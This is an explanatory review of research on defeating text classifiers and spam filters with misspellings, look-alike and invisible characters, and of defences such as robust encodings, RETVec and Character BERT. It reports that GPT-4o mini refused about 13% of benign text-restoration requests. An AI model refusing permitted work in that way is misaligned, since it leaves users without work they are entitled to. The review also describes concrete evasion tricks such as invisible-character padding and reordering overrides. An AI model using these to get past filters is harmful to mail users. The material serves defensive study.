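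Replacing unrecognised words with a neutral one would remove evidence that a spam filter needs. If the recogniser fails on a drug's name, the classifier receives "buy a now" and loses the most incriminating word. Something similar happened when Pruthi and colleagues used BERT to judge whether two sentences meant the same. The neutral version overwrote some correctly spelled names, which lowered accuracy on unaltered text from 89% to 84%. Under attack, however, its accuracy was still 82.5%, while undefended BERT fell to 31% after two edits.

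### Why both results can be right

Gröndahl and colleagues tested models on text that a program had altered without checking the models' outputs, while Pruthi and colleagues tested them against an attacker who keeps trying changes to find the most damaging ones. The same two models can therefore rank differently on the two tests.

Suppose a sender can misspell the key word of a message in ten ways. A word-level filter turns all of them into the same UNK and has, say, a 20% chance of letting that message through. A character-level filter still recognises most of the word, so each misspelling has only a 5% chance. A sender who picks one at random does better against the word-level filter, by 20% to 5%. A sender who can test all ten still has a 20% chance against the word-level filter, but against the character-level one the chance that at least one gets through is

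$$1-0.95^{10}\approx 40\%$$

if the ten chances are independent. In reality they won't be, since similar misspellings tend to succeed or fail together, but any independence at all helps the sender who can search. DeepWordBug searches for the important places in a text but not for the best misspelling to put there, which may be why it did not turn the ranking round.

Later comparisons with random edits support Gröndahl and colleagues. Tao and colleagues trained CANINE, a character-level model, and three word-piece models the same way, then had them rate how similar two sentences are. With 10% of characters replaced at random, CANINE kept 70% of its original performance and the others kept 49% to 55%. When whole words were removed instead, all four kept 85% to 90%. Lees and colleagues replaced letters with readable substitutes, such as "4" or "@" for "a", at rates from 10% to 50%. Their byte-level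 model beat the word-piece models at every rate, although none of the models had trained on such text. After training on comments with 30% of letters replaced, the byte-level model ranked toxic comments above harmless ones 86.0% of the time, as often as it did on clean text, while a comparable word-piece model reached 84.5%.

*Adv-BERT* (2020) covers a case between random edits and a full search. It tested typos chosen to fool BERT on two other classifiers. Both did worse, but the one that used character n-grams held up better. A spammer who experiments on one filter and then mails another is in roughly the same position. In machine translation, *Did Translation Models Get More Robust Without Anyone Even Noticing?* (2024) calls the evidence that characters or bytes make a model more robust "mixed" and adds that such models are much slower.

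The two studies also differ in how they handled spaces. Gröndahl and colleagues got their most dramatic results by changing the spaces, which Pruthi and colleagues did not allow. Gröndahl's n-gram detectors treated a space as one more character, but Pruthi's LSTM read the letters one word at a time, so it needed spaces to mark where each word ended. It might well have failed on text without spaces, even though it counts as a character-level model.

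A newer result suggests that models without a fixed vocabulary adapt better to odd spacing. *Distilling Token-Trained Models into Byte-Level Models* (2026) tests versions of a Llama language model on choosing how a passage continues when its characters are separated by spaces, as in the spam spelling "v i a g r a". After training on altered text, the word-piece version still scored 46.59, while a byte-level version improved from 48.78 to 56.07.

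The number of altered words matters too. If one word in a film review becomes UNK, the word-level model can still use the others. If leetspeak changes most of the words, the word-level model has almost nothing left to use, while a character-level model can still use fragments of each word. Neither study let an attacker search for the worst misspelling of every word against both kinds of model, so it remains unclear which would do better under that attack.

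Much also depends on which words the unknown token (UNK) replaces and what the model has learned about that token. The opinion in a review is usually clear from several places in the text, but a short spam message may be recognizable by only one word, which a single UNK can hide. In one of the detectors that Gröndahl and colleagues tested, UNK counted as a sign of harmless text, so almost any misspelling helped the attacker. The LSTM that DeepWordBug attacked on Enron mail had instead learned that unknown words suggest spam.

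A misspelling doesn't always become UNK, either. *Towards Robust Toxic Content Classification* (2019) points out that people can disguise an obscenity as an ordinary word such as "duck", which a word-level model then treats as the ordinary word. A character-level model has no automatic advantage here, since its input is also a correctly spelled "duck". Both models need the rest of the sentence to detect the disguise.

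The results of Gröndahl and colleagues probably apply better to the usual spam filter, because most senders apply a recipe to a large batch of messages. Pruthi and colleagues acknowledge that a real attacker may get only a few queries. But a sender who does send test messages first has more options for attacking a character-level filter.

### One code for many spellings

If the danger lies in the number of inputs an attacker can reach, a defender can reduce that number. Jones, Jia and colleagues (2020) did this in *Robust Encodings* by giving many spellings the same code before the classifier reads them. They began with 100,000 common words and looked for pairs that share a possible typo. For instance, "aut" could be a misspelling of "at" or "aunt". Giving both words the same code stops an attacker from using "aut" to make one look like the other, but the classifier can then no longer tell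 "at" from "aunt".

Jones and colleagues called these competing aims stability and fidelity. Stability is high when all the typos of a word lead to few codes, with common words counting for more:

$$\text{Stab}(C)=-\sum_i \rho(w_i)\,|B(w_i)|$$

Here *C* is a way of grouping the words, *ρ(wᵢ)* is the frequency of a word, and |*B(wᵢ)*| is the number of codes that the word and its typos can produce. Fidelity falls when several frequent words share a code. The program starts with every word in its own group and merges groups as long as this improves a weighted sum of fidelity (0.3) and stability (0.7). An unfamiliar spelling gets the code of the most frequent word it could have come from. For example, "aet" is a possible typo of both "at" and "abet", so it gets the code of "at", the more frequent word.

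The attacker in their tests could make one edit in every word, as long as the first and last letters stayed the same. Under this rule, "The movie was miserable" has 431,842,320 altered versions and the average film review has about 10⁹⁷, compared with 5 million if the attacker may change only two words. But these versions produce very few different sequences of codes. For 66% of the reviews there was only one, so no permitted misspelling could affect the answer. For nearly all the other texts, the researchers could run the classifier on every possible sequence and find its true worst-case accuracy.

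| System | Six tasks, unaltered (%) | Six tasks, attacked (%) | Film reviews, unaltered (%) | Film reviews, attacked (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 86.2 | 6.6 | 93.8 | 8.7 |
| BERT trained on random typos | 83.1 | 12.2 | 92.2 | 17.1 |
| BERT with the recogniser of Pruthi and colleagues | 78.2 | 35.3 | 89.6 | 53.2 |
| BERT with robust encodings | 76.1 | 71.3 | 83.1 | 80.7 |

The attacked figures in the bottom row are guarantees. The others come from a limited search, so a more thorough attacker could push them lower. Misspelling four words was enough to bring the robust encodings down to their worst case.

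The guarantee lowered accuracy on unaltered text by about ten percentage points, which is a lot for a filter that handles mostly legitimate mail. "Loan" and "lean" differ by one inner letter, so a grouping chosen only for stability would give them the same code, and a filter would lose a useful sign of spam. Jones and colleagues encoded each word separately and thought that using the surrounding words might recover some of the lost accuracy.

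Both robust encodings and the recogniser rely on the attacker keeping to the rules. In *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models*, Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues (2024) relaxed those rules one at a time. With all the rules in force, their attack on film reviews succeeded against robust encodings 0.96% of the time. The success rate rose to 98.09% without the restriction to lower-case English letters, and to 88.93% when the attack could change the first letter of a word. Against the recogniser, the attack succeeded 70.34% of the time under all the rules and 99.22% without the lower-case restriction. With no rules, it always succeeded against both.

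The rules came from research on which misspellings of individual words people can read easily. Spammers only need the message to be easy to read, not every word, and they have been breaking these rules for decades. "V!agra" contains a symbol and "vi agra" contains a space, so the guarantee covers neither.

Abad Rocamora and colleagues had more success with adversarial training than Pruthi and colleagues did. When they trained BERT against their own attack, limited to one edit, the attack's success rate fell from 64.0% to 20.3%, while accuracy on unaltered reviews fell from 92.4% to 87.2%. Their training probably worked better partly because they searched for the most damaging edit throughout, whereas Pruthi and colleagues periodically added a random selection of successful edits.

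Convolutional networks can have guarantees without a step that merges spellings, but so far these guarantees are weak. In *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025) calculated a limit on how far each inserted, deleted or replaced character can move a convolutional classifier's output. On AG's News, they could guarantee a correct answer for 38.80% of articles after any single edit and for 13.93% after any two edits.

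## RETVec, the character encoder in Gmail's spam filter

Robust encodings give a word and its misspellings the same code, but they also give some different words the same code. RETVec gives a word and its misspellings similar codes, so a misspelling should change the classifier's input only a little. In *RETVec*, Bursztein, Zhang and colleagues (2023) describe it as a text vectorizer, which turns words into lists of numbers that a separate network uses to classify the message. The researchers all worked at Google, which was using RETVec in Gmail's spam filter by November 2023.

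### Sixteen characters of 24 bits

RETVec encodes one word at a time. It writes the code point of each character, up to sixteen per word, as a 24-digit binary number, which gives 16 × 24 = 384 binary digits per word. According to the manual page for *text.utf8_binarize*, the encoder in Google's machine-learning library TensorFlow, the program pads short words with zeros and silently ignores any characters after the sixteenth.

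The digit with the lowest place value comes first, so the places are worth 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. The Latin "a" is 1 + 32 + 64 = 97, or 61 in hexadecimal.

| Character | Code point | 24 bits, smallest first |
|---|---|---|
| Latin "a" | 0061 | 10000110 00000000 00000000 |
| Cyrillic "а" | 0430 | 00001100 00100000 00000000 |
| Pill emoji | 1F48A | 01010001 00101111 10000000 |

Unicode's highest code point is 10FFFF, which fits in 21 bits. RETVec can therefore encode every character, including emojis that Unicode has not added yet, without ever needing an unknown token. The 2015 network had a 70-character alphabet, so it turned both the Cyrillic letter and the pill emoji into blanks.

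But the bits don't encode what a character looks like. The Latin and Cyrillic "a" look alike but differ in four of their 24 bits, while the Latin "a" and "c" differ in only one. Likewise, "i" differs from "1" in three bits and from "a" in one.

| Word | Bits that differ from "viagra" |
|---|---|
| niagra | 2 |
| v1agra | 3 |
| viаgra, with a Cyrillic "а" | 4 |
| vienna | 6 |
| viaggra | 9 |
| vigra | 11 |
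| v.i.a.g.r.a | 36 |

The encoder places "Vienna" closer to "viagra" than it places "viaggra", because the extra "g" shifts the last two letters one place, so they no longer line up with the same letters in "viagra". A classifier could learn to allow for this, but only from its own training messages.

RETVec therefore passes the 384 bits through a network that compresses them to 256 numbers. This network has about 230,000 weights, while an ordinary vocabulary of 32,000 tokens with 256 numbers each needs about 8 million, so RETVec is also small enough for a phone.

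### Training on misspelled words

Bursztein and colleagues trained the small network before attaching it to any classifier. They took 88.8 million different words from web text in 157 languages, then added 10% more entries made of random characters to prepare the network for words missing from its training data. They made 20 copies of each entry, 16 of which could contain typos.

The typos came in 22 kinds: eleven types of insertion, eight of substitution, two of rearrangement, and deletion. One of the substitution types uses homoglyphs, so the network has a chance to learn that the Cyrillic "а" can stand for the Latin one. The list has no separate entry for digits that replace letters, although a description of the public code, copied on the software catalogue Ecosyste.ms, mentions "LEET substitution" as well as homoglyphs. Even without a separate entry, random substitutions would occasionally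 produce "v1agra".

Invisible characters have no entry either. They can appear when the program inserts a random character from the first 65,536 Unicode code points, but any particular one will be rare. Emojis appear only before or after a word. In any case, the training compares spellings, not meanings, so it could not have taught the network that a money bag emoji means money.

Each word received at most four typos, affecting up to a quarter of its length. For "viagra" that means one or perhaps two, so "v.i.a.g.r.a", with five insertions, is well beyond what the network was trained on.

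Training used a loss, a measure of error, that depends on how similar the network's outputs are. The similarity *S* of two words is the cosine of the angle between their lists of 256 numbers, and it equals 1 when they point in the same direction. Every batch of training examples contains two versions of each word. For a word *i*, let *P* be the other versions of that word in the batch and *N* the different words. The loss, which its inventors named Multi-Similarity, is then:

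$$L_i=\frac{1}{\alpha}\log\Big[1+\sum_{k\in P}e^{-\alpha(S_{ik}-\lambda)}\Big]+\frac{1}{\beta}\log\Big[1+\sum_{k\in N}e^{\beta(S_{ik}-\lambda)}\Big]$$

Bursztein and colleagues set α to 4, β to 40 and λ to 0.5. If "viagra" and "v1agra" have a similarity of 0.2, the first part of the loss is 0.37, and it falls to 0.05 if training raises their similarity to 0.9. The second part penalises different words that are too close together. A similarity of 0.6 between "viagra" and "vienna" adds 0.10 to the loss, while 0.4 adds almost nothing. The loss therefore strongly rewards bringing misspellings together, but gives almost no reward for pushing different words further apart once they are moderately dissimilar.

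Some spellings are impossible to place correctly. "Niagra" is one letter away from both "Niagara" and "viagra", so training pulls it towards both.

Doing better on this training task did not make RETVec more useful. When the researchers replaced the small network with a more complex one based on a transformer (the type of network behind BERT), the loss fell by almost half, from 0.0248 to 0.0129, but accuracy on a set of product reviews also fell slightly, from 92.9% to 92.5%. Similarly, Pruthi and colleagues found that the most accurate version of their word recogniser did not give the best protection.

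### Accuracy on clean and misspelled text

Bursztein and colleagues compared RETVec with other ways of encoding text by training the same classifiers from scratch and changing only the encoder. The classifiers were an LSTM, a convolutional network and a small version of BERT. The four datasets were news articles, two sets of reviews, and MASSIVE, a collection of short commands to a voice assistant in 51 languages.

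Across all models and datasets, RETVec averaged 88.0% accuracy on unaltered text. A vocabulary of whole words came second with 87.1%, and SentencePiece, a widely used word-piece tokenizer, reached 85.8%. The convolutional network was the exception, averaging 85.9% with RETVec, 86.5% with SentencePiece and 87.6% with whole words. Its largest shortfall was on the voice commands, where it scored 66.7% with RETVec and 70.4% with whole words. A filter built on a convolutional network would therefore probably lose some accuracy on unaltered text by switching to RETVec.

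The researchers then put a random typo into a growing share of the words. These are the results on AG's News, averaged over the three classifiers. fastText uses word vectors built from character n-grams, and "bits only" means RETVec without its trained network.

| Encoder | No typos (%) | 20% of words (%) | 50% of words (%) | All words (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole words | 92.0 | 91.0 | 86.8 | 49.1 |
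| SentencePiece | 91.8 | 89.9 | 82.8 | 51.5 |
| fastText | 92.8 | 91.6 | 87.8 | 59.7 |
| RETVec, bits only | 91.0 | 89.6 | 85.5 | 68.5 |
| RETVec | 92.6 | 91.6 | 89.9 | 81.2 |

RETVec was almost 30 points ahead of SentencePiece when every word had a typo. The bits account for 17 of those points and the trained network for the other 13. The comparison favours RETVec somewhat because its network, unlike the other encoders, was trained on the same broad kinds of typo.

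With typos in only a fifth of the words, the differences are small because a news article has plenty of other words that indicate its topic. Typos do more harm in short texts. On the voice commands, which average six words, a 10% typo rate lowered RETVec's score by 7.5 points and SentencePiece's by 10.5. Spam text messages are closer in length to these commands than to news articles.

Deletions were the hardest typos for RETVec. Like an insertion, a deletion shifts the rest of the word, but it also removes information that the trained network can't recover. Insertions were a serious problem too without the network, which largely fixed them and also helped a great deal when neighbouring letters were swapped.

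RETVec lost its lead on unaltered text in a larger model pretrained on a large amount of general text. Bursztein and colleagues trained a full-sized BERT with each encoder and tested it on GLUE, a standard set of language tasks. It averaged 79.6 with SentencePiece, 79.4 with RETVec's bits alone and 79.1 with the complete RETVec. Both forms of RETVec still handled typos better than SentencePiece, but the complete version was clearly better than the bits alone only when more than half the words contained typos. For large models, the researchers recommend using the bits without the extra network.

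### Results against three attacks

Experiments with DeepWordBug and HotFlip showed that random typos are a weak test. Bursztein and colleagues therefore ran three attacks from the TextAttack library on 1,000 news articles: TextBugger, DeepWordBug and the single-word attack of Pruthi and colleagues. An attack's success rate is the share of a model's correct answers that it turns into wrong ones. The average success rate against the small BERT was 44.8% with RETVec and 71.3% with SentencePiece, but results varied widely between attacks.

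| Encoder for the small BERT | TextBugger (%) | DeepWordBug (%) | Pruthi and colleagues (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole words | 89.0 | 96.3 | 6.5 | 63.9 |
| SentencePiece | 96.9 | 95.9 | 21.2 | 71.3 |
| fastText | 75.3 | 80.5 | 13.1 | 56.3 |
| RETVec, bits only | 66.9 | 58.2 | 11.6 | 45.6 |
| RETVec | 67.9 | 56.8 | 9.7 | 44.8 |

RETVec failed more than half the time against the two attacks that can misspell many words, but it did much better than SentencePiece, which almost always failed. TextBugger may have been harder for RETVec because it can also split a word with a space or replace it with a related word, and training on typos helps with neither.

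In the last attack, whole-word encoding was more robust than RETVec. The same was true with the LSTM (7.1% against 11.9%) and the convolutional network (7.8% against 15.3%). This fits Pruthi and colleagues' argument about sensitivity, since RETVec gives each misspelling a different list of numbers, even if those lists are close together. RETVec was far more robust than whole-word encoding when the attacker could alter more words.

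The trained network added very little here. The average success rate was 45.6% with the bits alone and 44.8% with the complete RETVec, although the network had raised accuracy by 13 points when every word contained a random typo. Training on random typos seems to help less when someone chooses the typos deliberately, as it did when Ebrahimi and colleagues trained their network on random changes.

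The convolutional network was weak on unaltered text but not against the attacks, where its average with RETVec was about 43%, slightly better than the small BERT's. The published LSTM results are less reliable because the TextBugger and DeepWordBug figures are identical for all six encoders, which looks like a copying error.

### What Gmail's 38% means

None of these tests used spam, but Bursztein and colleagues also trained a version of one of the models in Google's email filter, replacing only SentencePiece with RETVec. At a false positive rate of 0.80%, recall rose by about 0.51 percentage points, enough to catch 38% of the spam that the old version missed.

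Google (2023) announced the change as an improvement of 38% in the "spam detection rate over the baseline". Android Central's *Gmail is now much better at detecting spam following major upgrade* accordingly told readers that Gmail was 38% better at detecting spam. If that meant 38% more spam caught, the old filter could have caught at most 72% of it, since no filter can catch more than 100%. The paper's two figures give a more plausible picture. If *m* is the percentage of spam that the old model missed, then

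$$0.38\times m=0.51,\qquad m=\frac{0.51}{0.38}\approx 1.34$$

The old model therefore caught about 98.7% of the spam in the test and the new one about 99.2%. Out of every 100,000 spam messages, the number missed fell from about 1,340 to about 830. The gain is worthwhile for a service with billions of users, but few of them would notice it in their own inboxes.

Google also reported a 19.4% fall in the false positive rate. This can't come from the same measurement as the rise in recall, which held false positives fixed at 0.80%. Moving a filter's threshold trades one kind of error for the other, so Google may have measured the two improvements at different thresholds. Android Central also reports a fall of nearly 18% in false negatives (missed spam). That doesn't match a 38% cut in missed spam either, but it would make sense if Google had chosen a threshold that reduced both kinds of error.

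At a false positive rate of 0.80%, the model would flag eight of every thousand legitimate messages. That would be intolerable if the model decided alone, but it is only one part of Gmail's filter, and other parts can overrule it or add evidence. The test collection may also have contained mail that was harder to classify than the mail in an ordinary inbox.

RETVec reduced computing more than it improved accuracy. According to Google's announcement, the model's use of TPUs, the company's own AI chips, fell by 83%. RETVec let Google shrink the main classifier without losing performance and split the work between the TPUs and the ordinary computers that feed them. Those computers send sixteen integers per word, which the TPUs expand into 384 bits. The TPUs store each bit as a 32-bit number, so sending the expanded form would take 24 times as much data. The paper also reports that the test model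 responded 30% faster.

RETVec can encode text faster than SentencePiece while using more total processor time. On a 16-core CPU, it encoded 1.2 million reviews in 570 seconds, compared with 877 for SentencePiece. It finished sooner by keeping more cores busy, but used more than four times as much processor time across all cores. With a graphics card, RETVec took 290 seconds and SentencePiece took 870.

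It is also unclear how much of the gain in Gmail came from resisting obfuscation, because Google's test data are private and the published results do not separate altered messages from ordinary ones. On unaltered reviews in six languages, RETVec was 3.2 percentage points more accurate than SentencePiece, so better handling of foreign-language mail could explain part of the improvement. Google's announcement lists homoglyphs, invisible characters and keyword stuffing among spammers' tricks, but an encoder that tolerates misspellings has no particular advantage against added words.

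### Where one word ends and the next begins

RETVec needs other software to split the text into words first. "V i a g r a" therefore arrives as six one-letter words, whose encodings have nothing in common with that of "viagra". The classifier can still learn that this series of letters indicates spam, but so can a classifier with an ordinary vocabulary, if that vocabulary includes single letters.

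Removing spaces causes the opposite problem. If the software divides text only at spaces, "claimyourprizetoday" is a single word, and RETVec encodes only its first sixteen characters, "claimyourprizeto". A whole message without spaces would be cut off at the same point, so the "love" attack of Gröndahl and colleagues should work well against RETVec. None of the published tests used text with the spaces removed.

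The limit of sixteen characters does little harm to ordinary text. About 95% of the words in the training collection fit within it, and allowing up to 32 characters did not make the classifiers more accurate. But a spammer could exploit the limit by putting sixteen invisible characters in front of a word, which would push all the visible letters out of the encoding. A filter could remove such characters beforehand or learn to treat them as a sign of spam, since hardly any legitimate word begins that way.

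*RETSim* (Marina Zhang, Vallis and colleagues, 2023) describes a related Google system that doesn't need word boundaries, because it applies the same 24-bit encoding to blocks of 512 characters, spaces included. A small transformer turns each block into 256 numbers, and the average over all blocks represents the message. RETSim finds messages that are nearly copies of one another, which is useful against a spammer who sends the same offer with a new spelling each time. It doesn't classify messages as spam or legitimate.

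The researchers tested RETSim on 5,252 spam emails from 196 campaigns. A spam classifier had let the emails through because of their altered text, and Gmail users had then reported them. The emails contained homoglyphs, invisible characters, rare Unicode symbols and random words in other languages. People sorted them into campaigns by hand, and the researchers scored how closely each method reproduced those groups, with 1 being a perfect match. RETSim scored 0.949, a Google model that compares sentences by meaning scored 0.903, and SimHash, an older method based here on character n-grams, scored 0.871.

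This is better evidence about obfuscated spam than Gmail's overall figures, because every message in the collection had already got past a filter. But it measures how well the system groups known spam, and a program can do that well without being able to tell spam from legitimate mail. In December 2022, Google had made RETSim its main tool for finding near-copies.

### Gmail after 2023

Google archived RETVec's public code in 2025 and stopped maintaining it, according to the notice reproduced on Ecosyste.ms. Gmail may still use RETVec, since Google can keep its own version, and TensorFlow's documentation still included the bit encoder in March 2026. RETVec has no numbered list of tokens, which a language model needs to choose the next token when it writes. This drawback may have limited RETVec's wider use. Bursztein and colleagues tried two ways around it, without a clear result.

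Google later emphasised other systems in its statements about Gmail. In *Email scams surge over the holiday*, Wen (2024), a product director, announced a large language model trained on phishing, malware and spam. It blocked 20% more spam than before and reviewed 1,000 times as many user reports each day. A second new model acted as a supervisor, using hundreds of signals about a risky message to choose which protections to apply. Users reported 35% fewer scams in the first month of that holiday season than a year earlier. The post does not mention RETVec. Its 20% figure is ambiguous in the same way as the earlier 38%, because it could mean a fifth more of all spam or a fifth of what the old filter missed.

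Both that post and Google's *Gmail's protections are strong and effective* (2025) report that Gmail blocks more than 99.9% of phishing and malware. This is higher than the 99.2% recall implied for the model with RETVec, but it describes the whole service, which can also use evidence about senders, links and attachments. Ramírez's *Gmail bloquea 100 millones de intentos de phishing diarios* (2026), based on an interview with Google's head of trust and safety, reports that Gmail now blocks more than 100 million phishing attempts a day. If 100 million were 99.9% of all attempts, about 100,000 would still reach inboxes every day.

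## Look-alike and invisible characters in real phishing messages

RETVec's published tests used misspellings generated by programs, and Google does not publish the spam that Gmail receives. *BitAbuse* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses disguised text that criminals sent to real people, taken from Bitcoin Abuse, a website where people reported emails demanding payment in Bitcoin. A typical email claims that the sender has an embarrassing video of the recipient and threatens to send it to all the recipient's contacts.

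The researchers took 262,258 reports from May 2017 to January 2022, removed those not in English and split the rest into 325,580 sentences. Of these, 26,591 (about 8%) contained visually altered words, mainly with letters replaced by look-alikes. The researchers corrected these words by hand, checking the full message when a word was unclear on its own, so every altered sentence has a plain version.

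### What the extortionists changed

In the disguised sentences, senders had altered 58% of the words and 26% of the characters, using 317 different symbols. They changed vowels most. The letter "i" had 34 substitutes, "a" had 28 and "o" had 27. By number of changes, "o" came first with about 180,000 and "i" second with about 146,000, but the consonant "c" was third. The count for "c" may be too high, because the counts for all the letters add up to about 820,000, while the sentences contain only 503,239 altered characters. Counting a symbol once for every letter it can represent would produce such a surplus.

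Many of the symbols represent several letters. Senders used the Greek "α" for "a", "o", "u", "d", "g" and "q", and "μ" for "u", "m" and "p". A person works out the right letter from the rest of the word, but a table that always changes "α" to "a" would turn "yαu" into "yau".

In the extortion emails, "your" had 369 altered spellings, "access" had 361 and "Bitcoin" had 268, many more than the 113 versions of "Viagra" that Hayes found in the mid-2000s. Senders also disguised ordinary words. They altered "you" most often, 15,103 times, followed by "your" and "to". Lee and colleagues think that attackers avoided altering important words too much so that the message stayed clear. A simpler explanation is that a program changed letters throughout the text, so the most common words were altered most often. The same letter is often plain in one place and altered in another, even within a single word,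 which also suggests that a program chose letters at random.

The share of altered characters per sentence clusters around three levels. At 7% to 9%, senders mostly added accents to vowels. At 32% to 34%, they used Greek letters, and at 66% to 68%, they mixed characters from many scripts, including an Armenian letter for "h". The three levels could come from three programs or from one program with three settings.

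### Restoring the text before classification

The defence that Lee and colleagues tested turns a disguised sentence back into plain English, as Lee and Ng's hidden Markov model did in 2005, so that an ordinary filter can read it. They compared five methods:

- A look-up table, SimChar DB, replaces each symbol with the plain letter it resembles.
- Optical character recognition (OCR) draws each character as a picture and takes the program's best guess at what it shows.
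- A spell checker replaces an unfamiliar word with a dictionary word that is only a few edits away.
- GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI language model from 2024, received an instruction to restore the sentence but no examples.
- Character BERT, a version of BERT that reads and writes single characters, trained on 60% of the sentences and their corrections. It predicts each plain letter from the characters around it.

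The synthetic alterations in the last column come from a program called VIPER, described below.

| Method | Real alterations, word accuracy (%) | Real alterations, word overlap (%) | Synthetic alterations, word accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character BERT | 99.8 | 99.9 | 95.3 |
| Spell checker | 89.1 | 87.3 | 71.3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 71.7 | 89.7 | 50.3 |
| Character recognition | 65.3 | 72.6 | 31.8 |
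| Look-up table | 55.2 | 65.8 | 33.7 |

A program that changed nothing would get roughly 42% of the words right, because that share was unaltered in both sets. The look-up table's 55.2% is therefore a small improvement. On the synthetic text, the table and character recognition both scored below 42%, so they apparently damaged more words than they fixed.

Character recognition failed because it treated each character separately. It turned a disguised "have started" into "hqva stqrtad", a mistake that a program considering the whole word would be unlikely to make. Character BERT uses the surrounding text, and its few mistakes tended to occur where several altered characters were next to each other, as when it restored one version of "Bitcoin" as "rktcoin".

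Word accuracy understates how well GPT-4o mini did, because it compares the output with the correct sentence position by position. If the correct sentence is "send the money to my wallet" and the model returns "send money to my wallet", only "send" is in the right position, so the score is 1 out of 6. Word overlap (the Jaccard score) ignores position and divides the number of words the two sentences share by the number of distinct words across both, which gives 5 out of 6 here. By this measure, GPT-4o mini came second on the real alterations, just ahead of the spell checker.

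GPT-4o mini also refused to restore some sentences, with replies such as "I'm sorry, but I can't assist with that", because its safety training led it to treat the threats as unethical content. Refusals made up 13.22% of the combined real and synthetic collection. If each refusal scored zero, the model had about 60% word accuracy and 93% word overlap on the remaining sentences. Its word accuracy overall was 52%, so refusals account for only a small part of its poor score. The 93% overlap is almost the same as Character BERT's on the whole collection, although GPT-4o mini had not trained on any of this mail. Larger and newer language models may well do better, but a filter can't depend on a model that refuses to restore about an eighth of the sentences.

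### Real and synthetic alterations

Researchers had mostly created their own disguised text, because real examples were hard to obtain. VIPER, the program introduced in *Text Processing Like Humans Do*, gives each character a fixed probability of being replaced with one of up to 20 look-alikes. It can find these by comparing 24-by-24-pixel pictures of characters, by searching Unicode's character names for variants of the same letter, or by using a fixed list with one accented form per letter.

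People coped well with VIPER's output, but software did not. Six volunteers restored at least 93% of the characters correctly even when VIPER had altered 80% of them. With 40% of the characters altered, three programs that label nouns, verbs and other word classes fell below 60% of their normal accuracy. The task most like spam filtering was classifying toxic comments, where the classifier did not lose 30% of its score until 90% of the characters had changed. Guessing scores 0.5 out of 1 on the measure used for that task, so a 30% loss is more than half of the way to guessing.

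Lee and colleagues applied VIPER to the 298,989 sentences that the extortionists had not obfuscated, giving each character a 20% chance of being altered. They then trained Character BERT on different shares of the real and synthetic sets.

| Share used for training | Real sentences | Word accuracy (%) | Synthetic sentences | Word accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 266 | 97.0 | 2,990 | 53.2 |
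| 5% | 1,330 | 99.2 | 14,949 | 70.9 |
| 10% | 2,659 | 99.6 | 29,899 | 87.9 |
| 20% | 5,318 | 99.8 | 59,798 | 92.4 |
| 60% | 15,955 | 99.8 | 179,393 | 95.3 |

A model trained on 266 real sentences restored real text more accurately than one trained on 179,393 synthetic sentences restored synthetic text. This is partly because VIPER's alterations are harder to reverse. VIPER used 525 symbols to the extortionists' 317, and its picture method can turn one letter into another, such as "h" into "b". It also alters every sentence at about the same rate, so it does not reproduce the three levels of alteration found in the real mail. A restoration method that does badly on VIPER's text may therefore do much better on real phishing, at least of this type.

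Repeated text is another likely reason. Extortionists send one message to many people, and many recipients may report it. Lee and colleagues divided the collection at random by sentence, so near-identical copies of a sentence could appear in both the training and the test data. A model that has seen a sentence can recognise it from a few legible letters. The 266 training sentences contained about 2,600 altered words, while the whole collection has 37,726 distinct altered spellings, so the model probably relied on familiar sentences as well as familiar symbols to reach 97.0%.

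A stricter test would keep all versions of a message together in either the training set or the test set, or train on reports up to 2020 and test on later ones. Lee and colleagues report neither. Their 99.8% is good evidence that Character BERT can restore further messages from campaigns represented in its training data, which would be useful to a filter, but it is much weaker evidence that the model can do the same for a new campaign.

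The effect on spam filtering is also unknown, because the researchers did not run a filter on the restored text. They also did not test the restorer on legitimate mail, where it might wrongly change a French surname or a Greek quotation. Restoration also removes the disguise, which Graham counted as evidence of spam, so it would be better to give a filter the number of altered characters along with the restored text.

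### Invisible characters and reversed text

Lee and colleagues deleted zero-width characters when they cleaned the collection, although extortionists were using them in the same period. *Bad Characters* (Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues, 2021) mentions that in 2018 the developers of SpamAssassin, a free spam filter, discussed how to handle these characters after finding them in emails that threatened to expose sexual material. According to *Fall of Giants* (2021), late in 2018 the security team Avanan found phishing emails that had evaded Microsoft's Office 365 protection by placing zero-width characters inside malicious links.

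Boucher and colleagues tested invisible characters, homoglyphs and two less familiar tricks, reordering and deletion. Reordering uses control characters that Unicode provides for mixing scripts such as English and Arabic. If a right-to-left override comes before the stored text "4321", the screen shows "1234". In one example, a person sees an instruction to send money to account 1234, but a translation program produces a French sentence with account 4321. Deletion adds an extra letter followed by a backspace, which removes the letter from the screen while both characters remain in the data.

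The researchers used a search program to choose positions for up to five such changes, and attacked eight language systems, all of which were vulnerable to at least three of the four tricks. Homoglyphs, reorderings and deletions reduced the performance of IBM's toxic-comment classifier by up to 75%, but invisible characters had no effect on it or on two other models. Boucher and colleagues suggest that these models' tokenizers drop invisible characters, or that the models were trained on text containing them.

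The attack worked almost as well without the model's confidence scores. Against a model that classifies how two sentences are related, it produced the attacker's chosen answer 80.0% of the time with access to the model's probabilities and 79.6% of the time with access only to its answer. A spammer could therefore run the attack without the scores, but the search still takes hundreds of queries per message, which a mail provider would have a good chance of noticing.

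To check whether these tricks work on phones, Salman and colleagues sent ten messages of each kind to an Android phone and an iPhone, both as ordinary SMS and over RCS, its internet-based successor. Homoglyphs and invisible characters arrived intact, but the sending app corrupted the control character needed for reordering. The researchers then altered 300 spam messages and measured how many each filter caught.

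| Filter | Unaltered (%) | Homoglyphs (%) | Invisible characters (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mezo (Android app) | 89.6 | 41.2 | 42.6 |
| SMS Shield (iPhone app) | 78.5 | 42.7 | 45.2 |
| VeroSMS (iPhone app) | 79.3 | 40.4 | 46.3 |
| BERT, trained by the researchers | 99.0 | 41.3 | 94.9 |

All three apps missed more than half of the altered spam, so look-alike and invisible characters can defeat filters that people use. BERT's performance fell only slightly with invisible characters, like that of some models Boucher and colleagues tested, but homoglyphs reduced it to the level of the apps. The experiment had no restoration step, so it doesn't show how much of the loss Character BERT could recover.

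### Text hidden by formatting

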